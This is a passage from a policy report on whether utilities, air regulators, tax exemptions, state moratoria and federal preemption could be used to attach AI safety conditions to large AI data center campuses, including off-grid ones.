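The court also reasoned more broadly that even if the commission could not have singled out miners on its own, the cabinet could direct it to do so for wider policy reasons, as long as the direction fit the overall aims of the utilities law. An AI safety advocate might find this reasoning more useful, because it does not depend on how much power a customer uses. But Riley described those aims as meeting the public's energy needs safely, reliably and fairly, in line with the government's energy policy, and a rule about biological weapons would be hard to fit within them.

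The reasoning would also be hard to use in the United States. The Canadian judges asked only whether the cabinet's reading of its powers was reasonable, whereas US federal courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. Governors generally cannot direct an independent utility commission's decisions.

The trial judge had thought the cabinet could pause service to miners but would need new legislation to impose a complete moratorium. Norton Rose Fulbright expected his decision to matter beyond cryptocurrency (*BC Supreme Court upholds temporary “freeze” on cryptocurrency interconnections*, 2024). In May 2024 the legislature gave the cabinet express power over electric service to miners, and in June the cabinet used it to extend the pause by another 18 months. In October 2025 the government moved to make the ban on new connections permanent, saying that scarce power should go to industries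 that create jobs (Daily Hive, *BC Hydro permanently bans cryptocurrency mining to protect power supply*, 2025). The permanent ban was in place by January 2026, according to CFJC Today.

### AI projects compete for 400 MW

In May 2024, while the case was under way, Conifex told BC Hydro that it would use its two sites for AI instead of mining, and argued that its requests could go ahead unchanged. The cabinet's June regulation still treated both sites as mining projects. The appeal court left the utilities commission to decide whether Conifex could regain its place in the queue.

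A ban on mining therefore gave a developer with a large, unfinished data center a reason to switch to AI. The province soon restricted AI projects too. Under a law known as Bill 31 and a new regulation, AI and data center projects of 10 MW or more must compete for electricity, while traditional industries such as forestry, manufacturing and mining for minerals are exempt from the competition.

BC Hydro opened the first round on January 30, 2026, with up to 400 MW available over two years (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Conifex's two sites would have taken three-quarters of that, and a 1 GW training campus would exceed the total. AI projects that had already signed an agreement for a detailed engineering study could stay in the ordinary queue. Conifex's sites were at an earlier stage when the 2022 pause began, so they would probably have to compete for the 400 MW.

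Companies had until March 9 to apply and post financial security. BC Hydro then checked that the applications met its minimum requirements, and shortlisted companies paid for a study of whether the grid could serve them. After seeing the results, they could change the price they offered and how much curtailment they would accept, according to BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections*. BC Hydro was due to tell applicants the outcome in mid-September 2026, but does not appear to have published a list of winners. It expects to hold the next round in early 2028.

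The province judges bids on price and on their economic, community and environmental benefits. It also considers "data sovereignty", which broadly means keeping Canadian data under Canadian control. That criterion concerns what a data center does with information and has no obvious connection to electricity. A government that can reward a bidder for protecting Canadian data could perhaps also reward one that agrees to independent tests of its models.

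A competition suits such promises better than an ordinary application for service, because nobody is entitled to win and companies competing for scarce power have a reason to offer more than their rivals. The province would need to publish the new criterion in advance and write the winner's promise into an enforceable agreement. It would also need bidders that train frontier models, and 400 MW may be too little to attract them.

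### What made the restrictions hold up

| Restriction | Legal basis | Computing covered | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of Greenidge's permit | 2019 climate law | Any, if the power plant's emissions conflict with state limits | Emissions | Court annulled it; the parties settled |
| New York's pause | 2022 law | Proof-of-work mining with its own fossil-fueled power | Emissions | Expired after two years |
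| British Columbia's pause | Cabinet direction under the utilities law | Cryptocurrency mining | Scarce power | Courts upheld it; now permanent under newer legislation |
| British Columbia's competition | Bill 31 and a regulation | AI and data centers of 10 MW or more | Scarce power and local benefits | First results due in September 2026 |

Each restriction had a basis in legislation, though British Columbia's first pause relied on a general power to direct the commission. No agency had to find its authority in a phrase such as "public interest". Each restriction was also clearly connected to the purpose of the law behind it, since officials could measure the harm in tons of carbon dioxide or megawatt-hours.

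Clear standards also helped. A miner in New York could tell from the 2022 law whether it applied. But Greenidge had to justify its mining without knowing what the department would accept, and the department lost the case because it failed to deal properly with the question of justification.

The time limits made the pauses easier to defend. A trial judge in British Columbia accepted the province's first pause partly because it gave the government time to study the effects of mining. But a temporary rule only postpones the problem. British Columbia used the time to pass a lasting law, while New York's pause expired without a replacement.

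### Why AI training is harder to single out

A Bitcoin mining machine uses chips built for that one job, so an inspector can usually recognize a mine from its equipment. AI developers use many of the same chips to train models and to answer users' questions, and can switch between the two without changing the building or its power connection. Enforcing a rule limited to training would require evidence about the software, such as records of the jobs the chips had run. British Columbia avoided this problem by covering all AI and data center projects above 10 MW, but such a rule applies in much the same way to a data center that runs a hospital's records system as to one that trains a frontier model.

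The reasoning in Conifex's case would not let a utility separate dangerous training from safe training either. It allows a utility to distinguish customers by how they use electricity, and a developer uses electricity the same way whether or not it has tested its model.

The location of the harm also matters. When a miner leaves British Columbia, the province has more electricity for other customers, and when a mine with its own gas plant leaves New York, its emissions stop counting toward the state's total. Either government can therefore achieve much of its aim by driving miners away. But if an AI developer moves a dangerous training run from British Columbia to Texas, people in British Columbia face about the same risk, and their government loses its influence over the developer.

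## Campuses that build their own power plants

A developer that dislikes a utility's terms can stay where it is and build its own power plant. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis for the market research firm Cleanview, Thomas counted 59 US data centers that plan to do this or already have. Together they would have about 90 GW of generating capacity. The plants being built now rely almost entirely on natural gas. A campus with its own plant needs less, and sometimes nothing, from the utility and the grid operator, but it usually needs a bigger air permit and a gas pipeline.

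### From backup generators to full independence

Developers use the term "behind the meter" loosely for arrangements that fall under very different regulators. The table compares these arrangements for a campus that uses 1,000 MW.

| Arrangement | Source of power | Approvals that fall away | Approvals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply with backup | The grid, with generators on site for outages | None | Everything an ordinary large customer needs, plus an air permit for the generators |
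| Co-location | A neighboring power plant that also connects to the grid | Those for some new power lines | Transmission service, a grid study and, in some states, a review of the arrangement |
| On-site power with a small grid connection | Mainly a 1,200 MW plant on site, with up to 250 MW from the grid | Those for most of the new plants and lines the utility would otherwise build | Electric service and a study for the 250 MW; an air permit and a gas supply for the plant |
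| Full islanding | Only the plant on site | Electric service, the grid study and transmission service | An air permit, a gas supply and, in some states, siting approval for the plant |

In all four arrangements, the campus still needs any water permits its construction or cooling requires, and zoning approval if the county has zoning. A new nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whether or not it connects to the grid.

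Regulators stay closely involved when a data center co-locates with an existing power plant, because the grid loses supply that other customers were using. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes two such arrangements in Texas. If ERCOT orders it, the data centers must cut their demand or switch to backup power, and the plants must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

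With a small grid connection, as with PJM's firm contract demand, the developer has to find other power for most of its demand or shed it if the plant fails. The utility can still set conditions on the connection, but the developer could give up the connection and lose only a quarter of its supply.

According to National Law Review, a provision of PJM's revised rules that FERC accepted in June 2026 lets the owner of a power plant beside a data center avoid arranging transmission service for the data center if the owner disconnects the plant from PJM and supplies the data center as an island, separate from the grid. The equipment requirements, curtailment orders and penalties described under FERC and PJM would then no longer apply. PJM's other customers would lose the plant's output.

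Running a campus as an island, disconnected from the grid, is hard to engineer. The heavy spinning generators on a large grid absorb sudden changes in demand, but an island has to absorb them with its own equipment. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and the company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth it. An island's power sources must also supply enough current during a short circuit to trip its breakers, and batteries and fuel cells supply much less than engines and turbines do.

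### Project Jupiter: a tenant and buildings, but no power

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County in southern New Mexico, is one of the best-documented off-grid campuses. Oracle plans to run about 1.3 GW of computing there for OpenAI. The county approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement. In *Building a sustainable future in New Mexico* (2026), Oracle said that staying off the local grid would benefit residents because the campus would not affect their electricity bills.

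In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits to build two gas plants, called East and West. They planned to keep each plant's emissions just below 250 tons a year, the threshold at which it would count as a major source and need a full review. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers offered to limit its operation so that it would emit no more than 248.9 tons. Regulators call a plant that avoids the full review in this way a "synthetic minor" source.

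New Mexico's Environment Department decided it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, and the department announced it intended to issue the permits. It then received about 7,155 public comments, and the state's environment secretary agreed to a hearing. In April 2026 the developers withdrew the applications and replaced the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and these should emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

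The dispute continued after the redesign. The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit proceeding in August. On September 17 it unanimously lifted the pause and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the remaining timetable unrealistic. In early November the state and the developers asked to postpone the public hearing. It was the first delay the developers had sought, and the buildings they had already put up still had no power (Gentin 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

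The fuel cells also need a gas pipeline. Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, plans a 17-mile, $60 million line, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). Only about 0.6 miles would cross state trust land, but the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026. She refused again in July, as Los Alamos Daily Post's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026) reports.

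By contrast, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the Green Chile pipeline's route across federal land under emergency procedures that cut the environmental review from about a year to 14 days, according to Construction Owners' *BLM expedites Green Chile pipeline review*. The pipeline was due to open in August 2026, but Transwestern now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

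Interstate gas pipelines need a certificate from FERC, so a campus that avoids the electric grid still depends on FERC. The certificate might also overcome the state's refusal. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company with a FERC certificate can take state-owned land for its route if it pays compensation. However, FERC could not use the certificate to demand tests of OpenAI's models, because the limits that *NAACP v. FPC* set on its authority apply under the gas statute as well as the power statute.

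OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has gone faster. It has about 1.4 GW of computing and more than 500 gas engines. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start operating very soon. A developer that builds a pipeline entirely within Texas deals mainly with one agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name.

### Fermi America: permits but no lasting tenant

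Fermi America has had more trouble securing tenants than getting an air permit for its campus near Amarillo, Texas. It planned up to 17 GW of gas, nuclear and other power on land leased from the Texas Tech University System, with only 200 MW from the grid. The state approved an air permit for about 6 GW in February 2026. But Fermi's first prospective tenant had pulled out in December 2025, its chief executive left in April, and satellite images that month showed no data center buildings, according to Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)*. In August the cloud company TensorWave signed a 15-year lease for a facility with 222 MW of power (Foley & Lardner 2026, *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease*), but that lease has reportedly ended.

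A tenant matters so much because an off-grid campus has to pay for its power plant up front. Holbrook and colleagues estimate the cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Lenders want a long-term customer before they provide the money, and customers want a credible plant before they sign. An AI developer willing to sign therefore has great influence over which projects go ahead.

Fermi's landlord, the Texas Tech University System, is public and could in principle write AI safety terms into a lease, as the Energy Department could. But the people who control a lease can also use that power to serve other interests. *Texas Tech chair pushed Fermi data center for lucrative deals* (Goldenstein, 2026) describes records showing that the chair of Texas Tech's board pressed Fermi's former chief executive for a controlling role and for a contract for the chair's own oil and gas company.

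### State laws that open the route

A company that generates power for its own use is usually not a utility. If it sells the power to another company, as many gas-engine suppliers now do, state law may treat it as a public utility, or prohibit the sale because the local utility has an exclusive right to serve that territory. FERC's co-location orders left these state rules in place, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out.

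Several states changed their rules in 2025:

- New Hampshire exempted electricity providers from most utility regulation if they stay disconnected from the existing grid.
- West Virginia expanded its program for microgrids, small power systems that can run separately from the main grid, and let them use gas and coal as well as renewable energy.
- Utah let customers adding at least 100 MW buy from private suppliers, including ones with no link to the utility's system.
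- Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public notice or hearing and no duty to consult local officials.
- New Mexico let microgrid operators bypass the renewable energy requirements that apply to utilities.

Developers have announced large projects under these laws. The first phase of the Monarch campus in West Virginia would total 2 GW, and Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale have agreed to a deal for 1.35 GW of it. Joule Capital Partners has ordered 4 GW of gas engines for a campus in Utah but had no tenant by mid-2026. Both campuses would run entirely off-grid.

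Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act in January 2026 to exempt fully off-grid suppliers from federal electricity regulation. FERC already has little to regulate in an off-grid system because no power enters the interstate grid. The bill would mainly remove doubt about whether federal rules such as reliability standards apply. Developers would still need air permits and any required pipeline certificates.

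These exemptions also free the supplier from the duty to serve and the rule against undue discrimination. An off-grid supplier in New Hampshire could refuse to sell power to an AI developer that had not tested its models, a refusal that an ordinary utility would struggle to justify. The off-grid supplier would have little commercial reason to refuse unless an insurer or lender insisted.

### How much on-site power is real

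Developers have announced far more capacity than they have built. Of the 90 GW that Thomas counted, only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites in Memphis and Southaven. Another 1.2% of the total was under construction, 36% had permits, and 60% was only announced or in early planning. Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, tracked 126 GW of planned on-site gas generation by August, and warns that some of these projects are unlikely to be built.

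Equipment orders are better evidence than press releases, because buyers have to pay deposits. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, though some of these are speculative purchases by companies without a site.

Forecasts of how much capacity will run are lower but still substantial. S&P Global expects on-site generation to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. The energy data company Enverus forecasts 22.5 GW between 2026 and 2030, or about 36% of the data center capacity added in the United States (Haubert 2026). Thomas estimates 5 GW at the end of 2027 if delays like Project Jupiter's are common, and 13 GW if every project with a tenant meets its schedule.

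### What on-site power costs

Power from an on-site plant costs about $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, including spare equipment, according to S&P Global. That is at least twice what large customers typically pay a utility, and the cost has risen 30% to 50% in two years.

Fuel is probably a small part of the cost of on-site power. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu), an engine that needs 8.5 million Btu to produce a megawatt-hour uses $34 of fuel, about a fifth of the total cost. Most of the rest pays for equipment, and the best equipment is scarce. The earliest delivery dates for new gas turbines are now after 2030. One buyer took over another company's place in the queue for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. Developers also use truck-sized gas engines, refurbished jet engines and fuel cells, which are often less efficient but arrive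 sooner.

A campus without a grid connection needs spare capacity because it cannot draw power from the grid when a generator breaks down or needs maintenance. A 1,000 MW campus with 50 MW turbines needs 20 of them running and might install 22, so that it can still meet its full load with two out of service. Many projects plan a wider margin. Project Jupiter's 1.3 GW of computing should need roughly 1.6 to 1.8 GW once cooling and other overheads are included, and its developers plan up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

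Whether the speed justifies the cost depends on what a year of computing is worth. Suppose that:

- a campus has 1 GW of computing, draws 1.3 GW around the clock, and so uses about 11.4 million megawatt-hours a year;
- on-site power costs $165 per megawatt-hour and grid power $80;
- the owner rents out the computing for $11 billion a year, the middle of Thomas's range; and
- the computing equipment costs $30 billion, lasts five years, and arrives only when there is power for it.

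If on-site power lets the campus open a year early, it brings in $11 billion that year. The equipment loses $6 billion in value and the power costs $1.9 billion, which leaves $3.1 billion for buildings, staff and profit. Each later year on its own power costs the campus about $970 million more than grid power would, so the $3.1 billion covers the extra cost for about three more years. If the owner has already bought the equipment and it would otherwise lose value in storage, the gain is $9.1 billion, which covers about nine years.

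These numbers help explain why many developers build their own plant first and connect to the grid later. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso, for example, will run off-grid for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably ask to connect it. But a frontier developer that sells access to its own models may earn far more than it would from rent. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that such sales can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the extra cost of on-site power is about 1% of revenue.

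### Who gains influence when the utility loses it

The same figures give a rough limit on what a utility can demand. If the grid could connect a 1 GW campus as quickly as the developer could build a plant, the utility's conditions would have to cost almost $1 billion a year before on-site power became cheaper. Model evaluations cost much less than that, so their cost alone would not lead a developer to build its own plant. A condition that delayed power for a year, or let an official stop a training run, could easily do so.

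Thomas argues that training is also the work best suited to on-site power, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after an outage, while an outage in a system that serves users cuts them off as they wait for answers. Campuses that train models would therefore find it easiest to avoid a safety condition that applied only to grid customers, even though they are the ones it would be most meant to reach.

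Utilities may get a second chance to exert control over an off-grid campus when it asks to connect to the grid. By then the campus is already running on its own power, so a refusal would leave it with expensive electricity but would not shut it down.

Air regulators become more important as utilities lose influence. Project Jupiter's buildings, for example, stood without power partly because the developers had no air permit. But cleaner equipment weakens this control. In Texas, the applicant for a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant paid a $900 fee and received a standard permit in 26 days. A regulator that spends less than a month on an application and checks only whether the equipment fits a preset category has almost no chance to bargain over anything else.

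Agencies that approve gas pipelines also gain influence, as New Mexico's land commissioner did when a pipeline route crossed 0.6 miles of state land. Counties gain influence too, because even an off-grid developer wants tax relief. Doña Ana County did not have to grant a 30-year tax abatement, so it could have asked for independent model evaluations in return, at the risk of losing the campus to another county.

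A campus without a grid connection would be harder to stop after it opens, since no grid operator can disconnect it. The closest equivalent is cutting off its gas supply. A pipeline company could close a valve, and most of the campus would shut down once any stored or alternative fuel ran out. But pipeline companies' tariffs and contracts, like utilities' tariffs, don't allow them to cut off a customer over a dangerous model.

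A legislature would have to write its law specifically to cover off-grid campuses. If Texas required a safety certificate before a utility could connect a frontier training campus, an off-grid campus would never request a connection, so nobody would check for the certificate. The state could instead require the certificate before anyone supplied the campus with electricity or started a large generator there, regardless of who owned the equipment.

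## Competition between states: Maine's moratorium bill and West Virginia's removal of local control

Even a campus with its own power plant needs state permits and, in most places, county or city approval to build. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt all large data centers for about a year and a half, but the governor vetoed it. A year earlier, West Virginia had taken away its counties' and cities' power to regulate data centers. If developers leave strict states for lenient ones, an AI safety condition in one state would achieve little. There is less evidence of such moves than one might expect, although training is easier to move than most computing.

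### Maine's bill and the paper mill in Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, covered data centers with a load of 20 MW or more. Until November 1, 2027, no town or state agency could accept an application for one or approve its construction or operation, according to the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*. The bill had no exemptions. Meanwhile, a council of state officials, utilities and other groups would study how data centers affected electric rates, the grid and the environment. The council's list of topics did not include what the data centers would compute.

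Maine legislators also considered a more flexible version, *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which would have let the state utility commission exempt a project that already controlled its site and had confirmed that the grid could supply it. The commission could have attached conditions only if they were needed to protect ratepayers, water, natural gas customers or reliability, so it could not have required a model evaluation.

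The House rejected an exemption amendment by 29 votes to 115. On April 14 it passed the bill 79 to 62, and the Senate followed 21 to 13, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill later that month because it would have stopped a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. She wrote in her veto letter that she supported a moratorium in principle and would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The mill had made up an estimated 22% of the town's tax base when it closed. The bill failed when the House voted 72 to 65 to override her veto, 20 votes short of the 92 needed (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 828V*, 2026).

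The Sun Journal reported that the Jay project would draw 82 MW, less than a tenth of what the largest AI campuses use. Maine had no large data centers at the time, so the bill would have had little effect on frontier training even if it had become law.

The project's future remained uncertain after the veto. The mill's owner filed new permit applications in November (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). A day later, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers. Mills had signed a separate law barring data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. In December, a state panel recommended rules that would remove several more incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

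### West Virginia removes local control

Governor Patrick Morrisey wanted West Virginia to be the easiest state in which to run a data center, according to The Observer. The legislature passed House Bill 2014 in April 2025. The House first passed the bill 88 to 12, Walker reported for West Virginia Public Broadcasting, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1, according to WVOW Radio.

The law covers data centers with at least 90 MW of computing load that start operating on or after July 1, 2025 (State of West Virginia, *High Impact Data Center Program*, 2025). Once the state certifies a project, counties and cities cannot apply their zoning, noise, lighting or land-use rules to it (West Virginia Legislature, *West Virginia Code §5b-2-21B*, 2025). They also lose authority over its building permits and inspections (West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, *West Virginia’s New Data Center Law Takes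 Money and Power*, 2025). A county board could therefore no longer stop a certified campus by refusing to rezone farmland. State air and water permits still apply.

The law also redirects property taxes, which normally go mostly to local governments and schools. Of every $100 million that a certified data center pays, $50 million goes toward cutting the state income tax. The host county gets $30 million, the other counties share $10 million, and two state funds split the rest. The state therefore has a large financial interest in each campus, which would make it reluctant to impose conditions that might drive one away.

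The best-known project since then is the off-grid Monarch campus, but the energy company Fidelis New Energy announced an earlier version of it in 2023, two years before the law. West Virginia also has plenty of natural gas. The law may have helped the campus grow, but it does not explain why the developer first chose the state.

A bill to restore local governments' powers was still in committee in February 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). For now the state is the main gatekeeper, and its legislature could make certification depend on an AI evaluation without involving any county. Such a requirement would defeat the purpose of a law meant to attract developers by asking less of them.

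### Moratoria in late 2026

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. The legislature had passed a one-year pause, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead (Hughes 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order stops state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers for up to a year while officials write permanent rules (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

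Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) estimates that the order halted $10 billion of development. At the earlier figure of $30 million per megawatt, that would buy computing equipment for only a third of a 1 GW campus.

Whether Texas has a moratorium depends on the definition. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) counts the governor's August audit as the second statewide block, because projects could not proceed until it was finished. The law firm Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) describes it as a pause rather than a ban. Heatmap also found moratorium bills in at least 15 other states, few of them likely to pass soon. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, plans to propose a moratorium in her next budget, though her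 state has almost no data centers.

Local moratoria are far more common, but counts of them vary widely. The National League of Cities listed at least 81 in August, while the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 in October. Some of the difference is growth. Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, reports that in one week of September eight places adopted new moratoria and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban. But ten weeks at that pace would add only about 80, so the two lists must also differ in what they include.

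Other counts mix rules in force with proposals. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports at least 26 local resolutions, moratoria or bans that California officials had passed or proposed since June.

Voters chose tighter control of data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026 by November 4, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks elections (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Greenwood adds that Memphis has a temporary pause and is working on permanent rules. xAI has already built two data centers there.

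### How many projects have opponents stopped?

The best-known early figure, $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed by local opposition over two years, comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs that tracks local campaigns against data centers. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. A dollar total depends heavily on a few huge projects and on the prices their developers announced. A project that residents oppose may also run late for other reasons.

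The research firm Sightline Climate counts projects instead. Its database contained nine canceled projects in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late. That figure covers delays of every kind, including those caused by shortages of equipment or power.

SemiAnalysis made the most direct test of whether moratoria work. It tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, permits, power use, public records requests and satellite images. In October it checked each project in areas with local moratoria. It expected delays to only 2.3 GW of the about 21 GW planned there, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. It expected 38 GW to open nationwide in 2027.

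Most moratoria did not affect a project's site, permits or timeline. A city's moratorium, for instance, does not stop a data center campus just outside the city limits or one that already has its permits. SemiAnalysis left out a state pause in Texas, which could affect far more capacity. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells forecasts of data center construction. Its method is still better suited to this question than adding up announced prices.

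These figures cover projects blocked, canceled or delayed. They do not include the number of developers who took a project elsewhere, which is needed to test whether strict rules only move campuses.

### Tax breaks that could carry conditions

Most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The exemption saves AI developers a lot of money because chips make up so much of the cost. A 6% tax on $30 billion of equipment for a 1 GW campus would be $1.8 billion, and the developer would owe it again each time it replaced the chips.

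Louisiana created an exemption in 2024, a few months before Meta announced its campus there. Other states have begun to reconsider theirs. In 2025 Minnesota ended its exemption for the electricity that large data centers use but extended the one for their equipment. Ohio's legislature voted that year to end its exemption, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. Hochul has said she will ask New York's legislature to repeal its exemption for the largest data centers. Some developers may not insist on every tax break. Microsoft, for example, promised in January 2026 not to ask for local property tax reductions.

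A legislature could attach an AI safety condition to a tax exemption more easily than to electric service, because no company has a right to the exemption. Virginia already requires data centers to create jobs and invest a minimum amount in return for its tax exemption. A state could also require a safety certificate, like the one a Texas utility might check before connecting a campus.

This would also give the state a reasonable penalty to impose after construction. If the developer stopped testing its models, it would have to repay some of the tax it had saved, so the state would not have to cut off a working campus. But a developer could refuse the condition and pay the tax, or choose a state that offered the same exemption without it.

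### What ties a campus to a place

A data center campus needs power most of all, but it also needs enough land, fiber-optic cables to carry data, and usually water for cooling. Many rural areas have the land, but far fewer have all of these.

Some computing also has to be near its users. Light travels through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a user 2,000 km from a data center waits at least 20 milliseconds for a signal to go there and back. That delay is serious for some financial trading and noticeable in some games, but it hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer.

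A developer can put a training campus almost anywhere with power, because no users are waiting for a training run to respond. Training still favors a single site because the chips constantly exchange results, but this constraint is weakening. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to another near Atlanta so that they can work on the same training job.

Once a campus is running, a company cannot move its buildings, substations and power plants, but it can still move the training work to another state. If Wisconsin required an evaluation before any large training run, Microsoft could use its Wisconsin campus to answer users' questions and train the next model in Georgia. Wisconsin would keep the jobs and the tax revenue, but its evaluation requirement would have no effect on the model.

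### Do strict rules only move campuses?

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of computing that relocated because of a ban. China cracked down on mining in May and June 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that the US share of the world's Bitcoin computing rose from about 17% that April to 35% in August. But a miner can ship its machines in containers and run them in a simple shed, whereas a frontier AI campus needs far more power and takes a year or more to build.

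The documented moves by AI and cloud companies have been much shorter:

- In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. Three months later Mount Pleasant, in the same county, approved 15 more Microsoft data centers.
- In August 2025 Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and changed the cooling system so that it would not need the city's water. State regulators approved its power agreement in December.
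- xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data center about a mile away in Mississippi.

In each case the developer found a different local or state authority without leaving the area. If a single county imposed a safety condition, a developer would probably do the same. A whole state is harder to avoid, at least for a developer that already has land and a power agreement there.

There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer moving a frontier campus to another state because the first state's conditions were too strict. This is only weak evidence that developers would stay. They usually keep their site searches secret, so a state may never learn that it lost a campus. The places that have gone furthest in setting conditions, such as New York, also had few frontier campuses to lose, and no state has yet tried an AI safety condition.

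There is better evidence that developers accept demanding terms in return for power. AEP Ohio's tariff makes data centers pay for most of the power they reserve, and customers still wanted about 13 GW under it. In August 2025 Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when the grid is short of power. Google said this flexibility can get a data center connected sooner.

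Google could predict roughly what those interruptions would cost. A safety condition with a fixed price and a firm deadline would probably be just as tolerable. If an official could halt a training run at any time, a developer with sites in several states would have good reason to train its models elsewhere.

### Federal pressure on state conditions

States that want to set AI safety conditions also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with laws identified as onerous could lose some federal broadband money.

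The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress has to override it. The order directed White House officials to draft such a bill, but directed them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. That exception applies only to the proposed bill, so it does not restrict the task force or protect a state's broadband money.

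Members of Congress have since written their own drafts. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

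A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

Under the House draft's wording, a county moratorium on data centers would probably survive, because it restricts land use regardless of what the computers do. A state law that withheld electricity until a developer tested its model would probably not survive, even if the legislature put it in the utility code, because it would target model development. A tax exemption that depended on testing is a harder case. The state could argue that developers could decline the exemption, but a court might still see the condition as an attempt to control how they train models.

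## Proposals to make construction depend on AI safety: the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill and its alternatives

A developer can avoid one state's conditions by building in another, but it could not avoid a national rule that way. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had proposed nearly the opposite in early 2025, with the government helping developers build faster if they protected their models from theft. Congress has adopted neither plan.

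### Which data centers the halt would cover

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data center during the halt. A site counts as one if it meets either of two tests:

- Use: companies use the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size.
- Equipment: the site can draw more than 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack of computers or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

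A 1 GW training campus would meet the equipment test, because racks of current AI chips draw far more than 20 kW. A liquid-cooled Bitcoin mine or scientific supercomputer above 20 MW would also meet it, even if it never ran an AI model.

The use test is harder to apply because the sponsors did not define "at scale" and a building under construction is not yet in use. A company could build an air-cooled data center with low-power racks, describe it as ordinary cloud computing, and run AI models there later. This loophole would help little with frontier training, which needs dense clusters of chips.

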